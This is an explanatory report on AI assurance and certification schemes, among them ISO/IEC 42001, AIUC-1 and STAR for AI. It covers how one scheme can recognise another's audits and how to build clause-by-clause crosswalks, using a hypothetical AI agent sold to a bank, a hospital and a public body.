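# Benchmarking and mutual recognition among AI assurance schemes

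## How certification works and how one scheme can accept another

An AI assurance scheme is a set of requirements for an AI system, or for the company that builds or uses it, together with the rules for checking those requirements and issuing a certificate. Standards organisations, regulators, trade associations and auditing firms can all write one. The schemes' requirements overlap but don't match, so a company with several kinds of customer may go through several audits that check many of the same things, while each omits something that another includes. Other industries had this problem earlier. The food industry has had a common benchmark for its certification schemes since 2000, and medicines regulators have agreements for using one another's inspections. These arrangements differ considerably in how much a customer has to take on trust.

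Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks such as looking up records, filling in forms and sending messages. Three customers want it. A bank wants to know that the company runs its AI work properly, so it asks for a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A hospital cares more about the agent itself, so it asks for a product certificate based on tests that the agent does not leak patient records or invent doses. A European public body wants a certificate that the agent meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, the Act's term for systems whose use could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The bank's demand is realistic. Microsoft already requires this certificate from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI, according to *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), an account by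 an auditor whose firm works in this market.

### The certification chain

Certification starts with the scheme owner, the body that writes the scheme and decides who may audit against it. Under ISO/IEC 17067, a draft guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), a scheme has three parts: a description of what is being assessed, the requirements it must meet, and a method for checking whether it meets them. A scheme owner need not carry out audits. ISO, for instance, publishes the 42001 standard but issues no certificates.

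The certification body audits the company and issues the certificate. The company chooses and pays this body, which gives the body a reason to be lenient.

An accreditation body confirms that a certification body is competent and impartial. For ISO/IEC 42001, Sigman explains, the accreditation body watches the certification body's auditors conduct a real audit, reviews its procedures and the competence of its audit teams, and repeats the exercise every year. Accreditation is not compulsory in many countries. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2021) notes that a certification body without accreditation may still be reputable, and ISO lets certification bodies choose whether to seek it. A buyer who sees only the certificate can easily miss whether its issuer is accredited. Sigman also describes an organisation that announced it was the first to hold a 42001 certificate before the final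 draft of the standard was out.

Last comes the buyer or regulator who relies on the certificate, usually without having seen the audit.

The food industry has the same chain, with one more body above it. A food certification body needs both accreditation that covers the scheme and a formal agreement with the scheme owner. The Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) judges the schemes themselves but does not certify or accredit anyone. This fills a gap, because accreditation checks the auditor and provides little evidence of whether the scheme's requirements are good. A fully accredited body can audit carefully against a scheme that demands almost nothing and issue an accurate but nearly useless certificate.

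### What a certificate covers, and how someone checks it

ISO's list of things that a scheme can assess includes products, services, management systems, data, designs, claims and people. Three of these matter most for the AI agent.

The bank's certificate covers the company's processes. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work. Sigman counts 38 controls, on matters such as risk assessment, policies and data management. A company that passes has a working procedure for finding and handling the agent's errors, but the certificate gives no figure for how many errors the agent makes.

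The hospital's certificate covers the product, which is the agent as the hospital will use it, with its instructions, tools and access to patient files.

The agent runs on a model that the company may well have bought from somebody else. The model's maker may have useful test results, but they cannot show how the agent behaves once the company has connected it to a hospital's records. The results also become out of date if the supplier replaces the model, and the hospital's certificate then describes a product that no longer exists. ISO recommends that a scheme state how much a product can change before it needs a new assessment. This matters much more for an agent with a replaceable model than for a simple appliance such as a kettle.

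The lightest way of checking is self-assessment, in which the company examines its own work and declares that it meets the requirements. ISO defines this as a first-party check, and it remains one if the company hires a consultant to do the examining, as long as the consultant acts for the company and under its control.

In an audit, outsiders assess the company. For ISO/IEC 42001, Sigman describes a first stage of one or two days, mostly on documents and the design of the management system, and a second stage of one to three weeks, in which auditors interview staff and collect evidence that the procedures operate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each of the second and third years. If the company's three customers each required a different scheme with this schedule, the company would host nine audits in three years.

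A technical test measures an agent's behaviour directly. For example, an evaluator might give the agent a few thousand patient questions and count the wrong doses. The result holds only for the cases tested, and an agent can meet endless others. Medical device regulators have long faced this problem with ordinary software. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report by Europe's standards organisations, explains that nobody can test software exhaustively, and that under the older EU device rules the official assessors therefore expected a full audit of the maker's quality system even where the law allowed a route based on product checks. Process audits and product tests each catch problems the other can miss, so neither can replace the other.

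The AI Act uses both, as well as self-assessment. CEN-CENELEC identify two routes under the Act for high-risk systems. In one, the company checks its own conformity. In the other, a notified body (an assessor designated by an EU government) examines the company's quality system and technical documentation. The notified body must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the company's. So two suppliers could both truthfully tell the public body that they had completed the AI Act's assessment, even though an outsider had examined only one of them.

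### Four ways of accepting someone else's work

The company wants fewer than nine audits. Its customers could help in four ways, each requiring them to accept something different.

| Arrangement | What happens | What the customer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation | Scheme owners replace several sets of requirements with one | The text |
| Benchmarking | A body judges several schemes against one common set of requirements and recognises those that meet it | The scheme |
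| Mutual recognition | Two or more bodies agree to accept one another's audits, tests or certificates | The audit or test result |
| Equivalence determination | An authority formally rules that a different set of rules gives the same protection | The level of protection |

Under **harmonisation**, the bank, the hospital and the public body agree on a single text. Governments do this when they base national rules on international standards, as the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* says its members should where they can. The company saves work because it writes one set of policies and keeps one file of evidence. It may still face three auditors, because agreeing on a text does not oblige the hospital to trust the bank's auditor. The auditors may also interpret the text differently. ISO warns that general rules leave certification bodies to fill in the details, and that the resulting assessments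 can differ significantly; very detailed rules prevent this but can make a scheme narrow and slow to improve. The common text may also leave out requirements that only some of the customers need. The bank has no use for a requirement about doses, and if the three drop it, no audit against the common text will cover it.

**Benchmarking** lets each scheme keep its own wording. Someone writes a common set of requirements, compares each scheme with it, and publishes a list of those that pass. ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards, calls this a threshold benchmark in its *Sustainability Benchmarking Good Practice Guide* (2019) and describes it as the most common kind. The company picks one scheme from the list, and if all three customers honour the list, nine audits become three. GFSI gives the food industry's slogan for this as "once certified, accepted everywhere". GFSI (2024) recognises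 a certificate only if the scheme behind it has completed the whole benchmarking process, so it would not recognise a food plant's certificate from a scheme still being benchmarked, even if the plant's audit was excellent.

A benchmark assesses schemes only against the criteria it includes, so it can miss both weaknesses and strengths. ISEAL warns that omitting relevant criteria can make poor performers look legitimate and encourage a race to the bottom, in which schemes compete by being easy to satisfy. GLOBALG.A.P. (2022), which owns a certification scheme for farms and benchmarks other schemes against it, reviews only the parts of another scheme that its own also covers, so stricter or additional requirements earn no credit.

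A more basic difficulty for the AI agent is that the customers' schemes assess different things. A management standard and a dosing test could both clear one threshold only if the threshold were very general. ISEAL's guide describes a choice between "broad and shallow" and "deep and narrow" thresholds. A broad threshold would let the company use the bank's certificate at the hospital, but the hospital would learn little about doses from it.

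Under **mutual recognition**, the customers keep their separate requirements but share the checking. The clearest model comes from trade. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) explains that under a typical agreement, a laboratory in the exporting country tests goods against the *importing* country's rules, and the importing country accepts the result without retesting. Neither country changes its requirements or declares the other's to be as good as its own. Regulators can also accept each other's inspections in this way, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) includes assessments, inspections and reviews in its definition of mutual recognition.

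In the example, the bank's certification body would learn the hospital's requirements, check both sets in one visit and send the hospital a report that the hospital agrees to use. This saves the company a visit, but the company still has to satisfy two sets of requirements, which is often the larger expense. Correia de Brito and colleagues attribute most of the cost of technical trade barriers to differences between the rules, which these agreements do not change. The hospital also no longer inspects the company itself. If the bank's auditors are good at reviewing policies but poor at testing medical software, the hospital may not find out until something goes wrong.

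ISO's vocabulary distinguishes recognising a result from accepting it. Recognising a result means acknowledging that it is valid, according to the definition that PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, reproduces. Accepting a result means using it. The hospital could consistently recognise the bank's audit as sound work but decline to accept it, because the audit addresses a different question from the hospital's.

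The phrase "mutual recognition" sometimes refers to countries accepting each other's rules, which is much more ambitious. Within the EU, and between Australia and New Zealand, goods that meet one country's rules can often be sold in another with different rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only these two examples, both resting on unusually deep economic integration. Recognition of this kind is closer in substance to the last of the four arrangements.

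**Equivalence determination.** The importing side decides, often case by case, whether another system's law protects people as well as its own, even if the details differ. Suppose the company comes from a non-EU country with its own AI law, and an EU authority had the power to rule that law equivalent to the AI Act. After such a ruling, the company could follow its home rules, pass its home assessment and sell to the public body without a second set of documents or a second audit. This would save the company more than any other arrangement.

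That freedom over details also creates the risk. The European rules might require that a person can override the agent, while the home rules rely on close monitoring and fast withdrawal after an incident. Somebody has to judge that monitoring and withdrawal achieve the same result as the override, and after the ruling nobody checks whether the company has an override. The ruling is also based on the foreign system as it was on the day of the decision, so a later change in the foreign law or a cut in the number of inspectors can make it wrong.

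### Duplicate work and lost protection

*Recognition of Conformity Assessment Procedures and Results* (2021), a recommendation from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), refers to avoiding duplicate procedures "which are not justified on grounds of safety and public health". Most of the difficulty is in deciding which duplicates are justified.

It is sometimes easy to decide whether one scheme should accept another's audit. Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, which Sigman says overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 in areas including risk assessment, internal audit and incident response. If a competent auditor examined the company's incident procedure last month and the procedure covers the agent, a second auditor who reads the same pages and interviews the same staff will probably add little. But if the hospital accepts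 the bank's management certificate in place of its own tests, nobody tests the doses. The hospital could avoid this with a top-up audit, a short audit of only what the accepted certificate leaves out, provided that the hospital knows what is missing.

The difficult cases are those in which two audits cover the same requirement, because the second repeats work but sometimes finds problems the first missed. Scheme owners deliberately repeat some checks. ISO describes programmes that recheck a share of finished assessments so that auditors stay attentive, knowing their work may be reviewed. If three customers accept one audit instead of each requiring their own, the company avoids two visits, but the customers lose two chances to catch a mistake. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the extra audits were catching and on what else could catch it.

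## What today's AI assurance schemes certify

A second audit repeats the first if both examine the same things, but the names of AI schemes are a poor guide to what they examine. Two unrelated organisations called BSI, one British and one German, have each published ways of assessing AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the same badge to companies that qualify through different audits. The table lists the main schemes and proposals that the AI agent's supplier could meet at the end of 2026.

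| Scheme | What it covers | Requirements and evidence | Who checks | Result and state of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | 38 controls; policies, risk assessments, records, interviews | Certification bodies | Three-year certificate; text from December 2023 |
| STAR for AI (Cloud Security Alliance) | Security of an AI service | A list of AI security controls; a questionnaire, plus an outside assessment at Level 2 | The company at Level 1, outside assessors at Level 2 | Entry in a public registry; list revised in July 2026 |
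| AIUC-1 (Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) | A particular AI agent | 51 requirements; policies, code, settings, logs, thousands of test prompts | Audit firms for the controls, AIUC for the tests | 12-month certificate with tests every three months; text updated quarterly |
| HITRUST AI security certification | Security of AI systems | Security controls such as red teaming, logging and change control | Assessor firms | Certificate |
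| British BSI's assessments | An adapted language model, or the risk management of an AI product | Performance tests, or a comparison with recognised risk frameworks | BSI | Assessment; launched in October 2026 |
| German BSI's A5 | AI systems of any kind | A baseline set of criteria | Auditors using an international assurance standard | Draft of July 2026 |
| AI Verify (Singapore) | AI systems | Tests and governance checks | Mostly the company itself | Voluntary programme |
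| Outside audits of frontier developers | A developer's safety controls | Undefined | Any outside auditor or evaluator | White House accord of September 2026 |

### Certifying the company

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best established of these schemes. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates, according to CEPA, a think tank.

Much of the evidence that auditors examine consists of documents. *ISO 42001 Certification*, by the audit firm CertPro, describes a 30-minute meeting that settles which AI systems the audit will cover. CertPro's auditors then compare the company's risk assessments, impact assessments and other documents with the standard. One of these documents, the Statement of Applicability, lists the controls that the company applies and its reasons for leaving out others. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have had quite different audits.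 CEPA notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained their certificates for parts of their AI operations, so the bank in the example should check that the supplier's certificate covers the agent.

The standard is also very broad. HITRUST, an American organisation with its own AI security certification, points out that a company must consider whether climate change is relevant to it, and that the standard intentionally doesn't cover AI security in depth. HITRUST has a commercial interest in making this criticism, but the standard covers everything from competitors to data quality in 38 controls, so it can't cover any one topic in much detail.

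Accreditation of ISO/IEC 42001 auditors is recent. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that received its own in May 2025. Britain's national accreditation body granted its first accreditation, to the British Standards Institution, in January 2026, CEPA reports. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the rules for these auditors.

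### Certifying the agent

AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent, so it comes much closer to what the hospital wants. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The July 2026 text accompanies *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, because AIUC merged two of the 53 numbered ones into others. Fifteen concern accountability, such as plans for security breaches and checks on suppliers. Only two concern harm to society, one on cyberattacks and one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Some requirements are optional, and others apply only to agents with certain abilities.

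Six of the 51 require outsiders to test the agent at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's intended scope, invented facts, misuse of tools, and any other risks the company has listed.

AIUC gives an example of how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Suppose the risk is that an agent pays a refund without authority. An auditor reviews the settings that limit which payment tools the agent can use, the caps on transactions, and the records of past tool calls. Separately, a tester tries to get the agent to exceed its authority, because an auditor who saw only the settings would have to assume that they work. The report then records the pass mark, what went wrong, the repair and the retest.

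The hospital still couldn't tell from the certificate alone whether anyone had tested for wrong drug doses. None of the 51 requirements mentions doses, and the text gives healthcare advice as an example of something an agent might need to refuse as outside its scope. A tester could treat a wrong dose as an invented fact or, only if the company put doses on its list, as one of the further risks.

Even a thorough test applies only to the configuration tested. Moras reports in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that Cursor, a company whose agents write software, earned the certification after two rounds of tests with several thousand scenarios, run on "a representative enterprise configuration". A customer with unusual settings is therefore relying on tests of a slightly different product. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, adds in *What to Make of AIUC-1,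 a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which model versions the audit covered.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which makes customer-service agents. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. Frequent updates suit a fast-changing technology, but two certificates issued six months apart can rest on different requirements, and any comparison with another scheme soon goes out of date.

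Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, says that the audit firm collects evidence on the company's controls and writes a report, while AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate. AIUC accredits the audit firms itself, whereas certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 can get accreditation from an outside body. Zeltser compares AIUC's arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents caused losses, which gives AIUC a reason to be strict.

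At least seven firms now do AIUC-1 audits. Sensiba lists itself, Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind, and Britain's BSI offers the audit of operational controls (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Sensiba had provisional accreditation while its first audit was observed, and announced full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026).

Certificate holders mostly announce their own certification, and each tends to describe itself as the first in some category. Fieldguide (2026) was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to be certified, KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms, and BlackLine was the first "agentic financial operations platform", according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The list of holders is probably short, since companies can still easily find a category in which to be first.

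### Security, performance and national schemes

HITRUST's certification covers the security of AI systems but not other aspects of AI management. Its requirements include red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find weaknesses), security training for the people who build and use AI, control over changes to models and their tools, and logs of the system's inputs and outputs. HITRUST presents the certification as a companion to ISO/IEC 42001 and publishes a crosswalk between the two, but warns that its requirements may not fully cover the related ISO clauses.

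BSI, a British standards and certification company, works under other owners' schemes and also sells its own. In October 2026 it launched schemes for biometric systems, language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the language-model service as independent testing of a client's adapted model for quality, safety and fitness for purpose. In the risk management service, assessors instead compare how a company identifies and controls an AI product's risks with recognised frameworks. BSI lists both services as assessments and offers ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 under the heading "Get Certified", so the two assessments are not equivalent to certificates.

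Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a draft called A5 (AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture) in July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. According to usd's *A5* (2026), a summary by a security consultancy, the first criteria form a baseline module for any technology or use. The audit method follows C5, the BSI's existing approach for cloud services, and is based on ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard.

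This choice matters for recognition because certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 work under different rules, chiefly ISO/IEC 17021-1, as Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* sets out. An A5 auditor and an ISO auditor could review the same risk assessment and each produce documents that the other's customers don't know how to use.

Singapore's AI Verify is less demanding. It is a voluntary framework that companies mostly use to test their own systems, which fits what CEPA describes as Singapore's preference for voluntary governance and testing. The AI Verify Foundation has more than 50 general members, including cloud providers and a bank, according to Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. If the supplier ran the tests itself, the hospital might want to see the results but would have little reason to drop its own tests.

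Outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are at an earlier stage. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs an audit firm that would gain from a rule favouring accredited auditors. German testing organisations have a similar commercial interest, and TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* calls for independent audits and a binding international safety framework. Even a good audit of this kind would cover only one component of the hospital's agent.

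### How STAR for AI builds on an ISO certificate

The Cloud Security Alliance already accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates within its own scheme, STAR for AI. The scheme's requirements come from the AI Controls Matrix. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire on how it applies these controls, without an outside audit. It can also earn an extra badge by having a software tool validate its answers.

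Level 2 opened in November 2025. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certification body, a completed questionnaire, and a score from the software tool. The Alliance relied on the certification body's audit of the company's AI management instead of repeating it, and added questions about topics such as poisoned models and contaminated training data, which a general management audit may barely cover.

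This is small-scale, one-way recognition. The Alliance accepts the ISO certificate, but a STAR listing doesn't exempt anyone from an ISO audit. The Alliance didn't have to negotiate an agreement, because a scheme owner can decide alone what evidence to accept.

The added part was weaker than a top-up audit, though, because the company answered the questions itself and software scored the answers. The company could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented the gaps with a plan and a date for closing them. So outsiders had audited only the general part of the evidence. The part specific to AI security, presumably the reason a customer would ask for STAR, came from the company's own answers. The Alliance called this an initial version and expected to strengthen it.

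Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now describes Level 2 as independent assessment, with the matrix controls assessed on top of the ISO certificate, which fixes much of the weakness. The Alliance has also opened a route that starts from ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and does not require ISO/IEC 42001. Companies can also extend a SOC 2 engagement, an accountant's examination of a service company's controls that is common in the United States. The Alliance published version 1.1 of the matrix in July 2026.

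A company can earn a Level 2 badge by either ISO route. The first requires an outside audit of its system for managing AI, while the second requires an outside audit of its system for managing information security and then of the Alliance's AI controls. The bank needs to know the route as well as the level, because it asked for ISO/IEC 42001 and so could accept a badge earned by the first route but would have good reason to refuse one earned by the second.

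### Eighteen initiatives and few certificates

Zenity counted 18 AI security initiatives in August 2026, after at least six new ones had started within five months. Seven of the 18 work on agents, and Zenity found no visible coordination between most of them. Six of the seven, including the Cloud Security Alliance and the US standards agency NIST, belong to the same broadly Western network, and several share corporate backers. The seventh is a Chinese standards committee whose drafters are domestic companies and research institutes.

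The count is a poor measure of how many audits a supplier faces. It includes a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a project that uses AI to search for them, neither of which certifies anything. Only two or three of the 18 work on certification and compliance. Zenity sells products in this market and chose its own categories, so the numbers are rough, but many more groups write guidance than check it, and some miscounting wouldn't change that.

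Uncoordinated guidance can still reach the supplier later, through the schemes that draw on it. AIUC-1 already turns several outside documents into requirements, including NIST's risk management framework and a list of common weaknesses in language-model applications from OWASP, another of the seven. If those groups settle on incompatible ways to identify an agent or limit its permissions, schemes built on their work will probably have incompatible requirements too.

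### Which overlaps are duplication

Two checks duplicate each other when they examine the same object using the same evidence. If the object or the evidence differs, the checks are complementary, and dropping one loses information. Whole schemes rarely duplicate each other by this test, but individual requirements often do.

The bank's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate for the same agent may well rest on some of the same documents. About fifteen of AIUC-1's requirements call mainly for a policy, a plan or a record, such as an acceptable-use policy, a list of applicable laws or a procedure for checking suppliers. If an ISO auditor has already read these documents and they haven't changed, reading them again duplicates work. Sensiba reports that, for this reason, companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have a head start on AIUC-1, particularly in governance and data security.

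AIUC-1 testing tries a few thousand ways around the rule against unauthorised payments, whereas an ISO auditor reads the rule without testing it this way. Schellman and Sensiba, which sell both certificates, describe them as complementary. Zeltser criticises AIUC's structure at some length but agrees that the certificates are complementary and advises buyers to check for both. Fieldguide holds both, along with a SOC 2 report.

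Whole schemes come closest to duplicating each other on security. HITRUST and AIUC-1 both require logs of the agent's activity, change controls and an incident plan, and one set of records could often satisfy both. Red teaming is harder to share, because HITRUST requires security evaluations of this kind while AIUC-1 requires outside tests every quarter. A recent AIUC test might satisfy HITRUST, but a company's internal exercise from last year could not replace AIUC's next quarterly test.

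Tests with similar names can also cover different things. The British BSI's language-model assessment and AIUC-1's test for invented facts might use much the same questions, but BSI might test the supplier's adapted model before the supplier connects it to patient records, while AIUC tests the finished agent. If both test the finished agent, one of the tests is probably redundant.

An AI system can change after it has been assessed. AIUC's filing lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model version, instructions, tools or permissions, or group of users. It recommends reassessing only the affected parts if the company can show that the rest is unchanged. For example, if a supplier replaces its model in March, a January test of the old model can't replace an April test of the new one, even if the questions are identical. The January review of the supplier's acceptable-use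 policy may still be valid.

The opposite case, in which two schemes examine the same object against different requirements, is common in Europe. In July 2026 CEN-CENELEC published the first European standard written to help companies comply with the AI Act. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how a company organises its work, so auditors for the two standards will ask for many of the same documents. But CEPA concludes that the standards are not interchangeable, because the European one targets specific legal duties of companies that provide high-risk AI. CEPA expects companies to adopt both, at a cost that large companies can absorb but small ones may struggle with. A sensible way to reduce that cost is to collect the documents once and let each auditor ask what their own standard requires.

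Audit firms already sell assessments against several schemes. Schellman offers ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1, SOC 2 and HITRUST work, and advertises the convenience of using a single assessor. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, joined AIUC in offering what they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai describes it as a SOC 2 examination combined with AIUC-1 certification. Using a single assessor means fewer visits for the supplier, even if no scheme recognises another. But four certificates from one firm may rest on a single reading of the evidence, and a mistake in that reading would affect all of them. AIUC itself warns that reliance on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence".

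## How to compare requirements clause by clause

To find out which audits repeat each other, somebody has to compare what two schemes require. The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that relates the requirements of one document to those of another. Suppose the hospital has its own list of requirements for AI agents, and the supplier offers its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. A good crosswalk would show which of the hospital's requirements the certificate covers and which the hospital still has to check. Many published crosswalks can't do this, because they record only that two requirements are related.

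### The procedure

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe a NIST method for making crosswalks in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They designed it for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other subjects.

The mapper first states the use case, which covers who will use the crosswalk and why, which parts of each document it compares, in which direction, and how thoroughly. The hospital's safety team might need to know which of the hospital's requirements an ISO/IEC 42001 audit fully covers. A supplier preparing for its first audit wants to find any ISO clause that might help, so it would welcome loose connections that would mislead the hospital. Scarfone and colleagues warn that users of a crosswalk with no stated purpose have to guess what it means.

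The next step is to choose a relationship style. The simplest style lists bare pairs, and NIST reserves the term "concept crosswalk" for it. A supportive mapping records whether fulfilling one requirement helps to fulfil another, and whether that help is essential or just one way to fulfil it. It can also record a contradiction, for example if one scheme requires a company to delete chat logs after 30 days and another requires it to keep them for a year. A set theory mapping records how much of one requirement the other contains. This style is the most useful for recognition, but it has no label for contradictions, so the mapper should note them separately.

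The mapper then judges each pair. In a set theory mapping, this includes choosing whether to compare the requirements by their wording, their meaning, or the result of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two almost identically worded NIST requirements on managing identities and credentials, one covering "users" and the other "individuals". The two only overlap when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people.

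Finally, the mapper records the reason for each judgement, so that a reader who disagrees can see where. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend mapping a sample first and having other experts review it, which limits the effect of one person's bias.

### Five relationships and their direction

Suppose one requirement on the hospital's list is that the company tests the agent for wrong doses and leaked records. A scheme's requirement can relate to it in five ways.

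| The scheme's requirement is | Example | Hospital's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Test that doses are right and records stay private | Met |
| A superset (broader) | Test for wrong doses, leaked records and invented drug names | Met |
| A subset (narrower) | Test for wrong doses | Partly met |
| Intersecting | Test for wrong doses and invented drug names | Partly met |
| Not related | Train staff in the company's AI policy | Not met |

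The choice between "subset of" and "superset of" depends on which document the label describes, and NIST's own publications differ on this. In one row that Scarfone and colleagues reproduce, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework comes first and its Privacy Framework second. The cybersecurity requirement is to manage and protect physical access to assets, and the privacy requirement is to manage physical access to data and devices. The label is "superset of", so it describes the first document relative to the second. NIST also runs a public catalogue of mappings, the Online Informative References (OLIR) programme. Its guide for submitters, *National OLIR Program* (2024), defines the label as describing the second document relative to the first, so under that definition the same row should read "subset of". A reader who gets the direction wrong will think that a narrow requirement covers a broad one.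 The safest fix is to write out the relationship in each row, as in "the scheme's requirement includes everything in the hospital's".

A superset must also demand more, and a vague requirement often looks broader than it is. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024), an overview of the same catalogue, compares a general requirement to manage identities and credentials with a detailed control on how systems authenticate to cryptographic modules. The detailed control falls within the subject of the general one, but a company could manage its credentials reasonably well without doing what the control specifies. Similarly, "the company manages the risks of its AI" includes wrong doses as a subject but doesn't require anyone to test for them. The hospital needs a mapper who compares what the company has to do, because one who compares only subjects would count the hospital's dose test as covered.

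### Mapped and met

Suppose a benchmark has 40 requirements. A mapper finds that a scheme has an equal requirement for 18 of them and a broader one for 8. The scheme partly overlaps with another 9 and has nothing for the remaining 5. Two quite different percentages follow:

- Mapped: (18 + 8 + 9) / 40 = 35 / 40, or about 88%.
- Met: (18 + 8) / 40 = 26 / 40, or 65%.

The scheme's owner could truthfully advertise that the scheme maps to 88% of the benchmark. A buyer would probably take this to mean that a certified company meets 88% of the benchmark's requirements, but the scheme ensures only 65%. Giving half credit for each partial overlap would produce 76%, which is no better, because the missing part of a requirement may be the important part.

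The list of 14 requirements that the scheme doesn't fully meet is more useful than either percentage. It shows that a top-up audit would have to cover five whole requirements and the missing parts of nine others. The percentages also treat all requirements as equally important, so a scheme that omitted only the dose test could still score 98%.

Before marking a requirement as partly met, the mapper should check whether several of the scheme's clauses together meet it in full. For example, if the hospital requires tests for both wrong doses and leaked records, a scheme that covers wrong doses in one clause and leaked records in another meets the requirement.

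The share of the benchmark that the scheme covers can differ from the share of the scheme that the benchmark covers. If each of the 35 matches involves a different requirement of the scheme, and 15 more requirements have no counterpart in the benchmark, the scheme has 50 requirements. If the scheme's requirement is the narrower one in four of the nine partial overlaps, the benchmark fully covers those four and the 18 equal requirements, or 22 of 50 (44%). It only partly covers the eight broader requirements that counted in the scheme's favour. So the benchmark's owner might accept the scheme's audits with a top-up, while the scheme's owner would have good reason to refuse an audit against the benchmark.

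### What two published AI crosswalks show

NIST publishes a crosswalk from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide with 72 desired outcomes, to ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs every outcome with at least one ISO entry, but doesn't indicate how closely they match, so it doesn't show how much of the framework an ISO-certified company meets.

Some rows look like close matches. For example, the outcome Govern 2.2, under which staff and partners receive training in AI risk management, is paired with the ISO clause on competence. A mapper would still need to check whether that clause covers partners, but the gap is probably small.

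Other rows are much weaker. Under Measure 2.7, the outcome is that the company evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. The crosswalk lists seven ISO entries for it, on data for development, roles and responsibilities, alignment with other policies, impact assessment, objectives for responsible development, design documentation, and objectives for responsible use. Judging by their titles, none of the seven requires anyone to test the system by attacking it. The ISO entry on verification and validation seems the obvious match, but the crosswalk lists it beside Measure 2.6, the outcome on safety, and not beside Measure 2.7.

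Manage 2.4 concerns the ability to disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. The four ISO entries mapped to it cover intended use, information for users, technical documentation and processes for responsible design. A company could meet all four and still have nobody on duty at night with the authority to switch the system off.

Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) is more informative. It maps each ISO/IEC 42001 clause to a catalogue of security and AI controls and labels each pair with one of NIST's set relationships. For clause 4.1, on understanding the organisation and its context, it lists 11 controls, of which ten intersect with the clause and one contains it. No clause from 4.1 to 6.1.2 has an equal control. Unlike a list of unlabelled pairs, this mapping shows that a company can't simply exchange one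 document for the other.

The labels still need to be read with care. Clause 4.4, which covers the AI management system as a whole, is labelled a subset of a control that requires policies and practices for managing AI risks to be in place, transparent and effective. Taken literally, this label means that a company that satisfies the control also satisfies clause 4.4. But the control covers a broad subject and its requirements are rather vague. It doesn't mention improvement, while clause 4.4 requires the company to keep improving its management system.

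The scores beside the labels add little, because in these rows every intersecting pair gets a 5 and every subset a 10. Under NIST's submission guide, only equal requirements get a 10, and a subset gets at most a 9 because a small subset may leave out nearly all of the larger requirement. The mapping also omits the text of the ISO clauses, which readers have to buy, and most of its notes are blank, so readers usually can't see the reason for a judgement.

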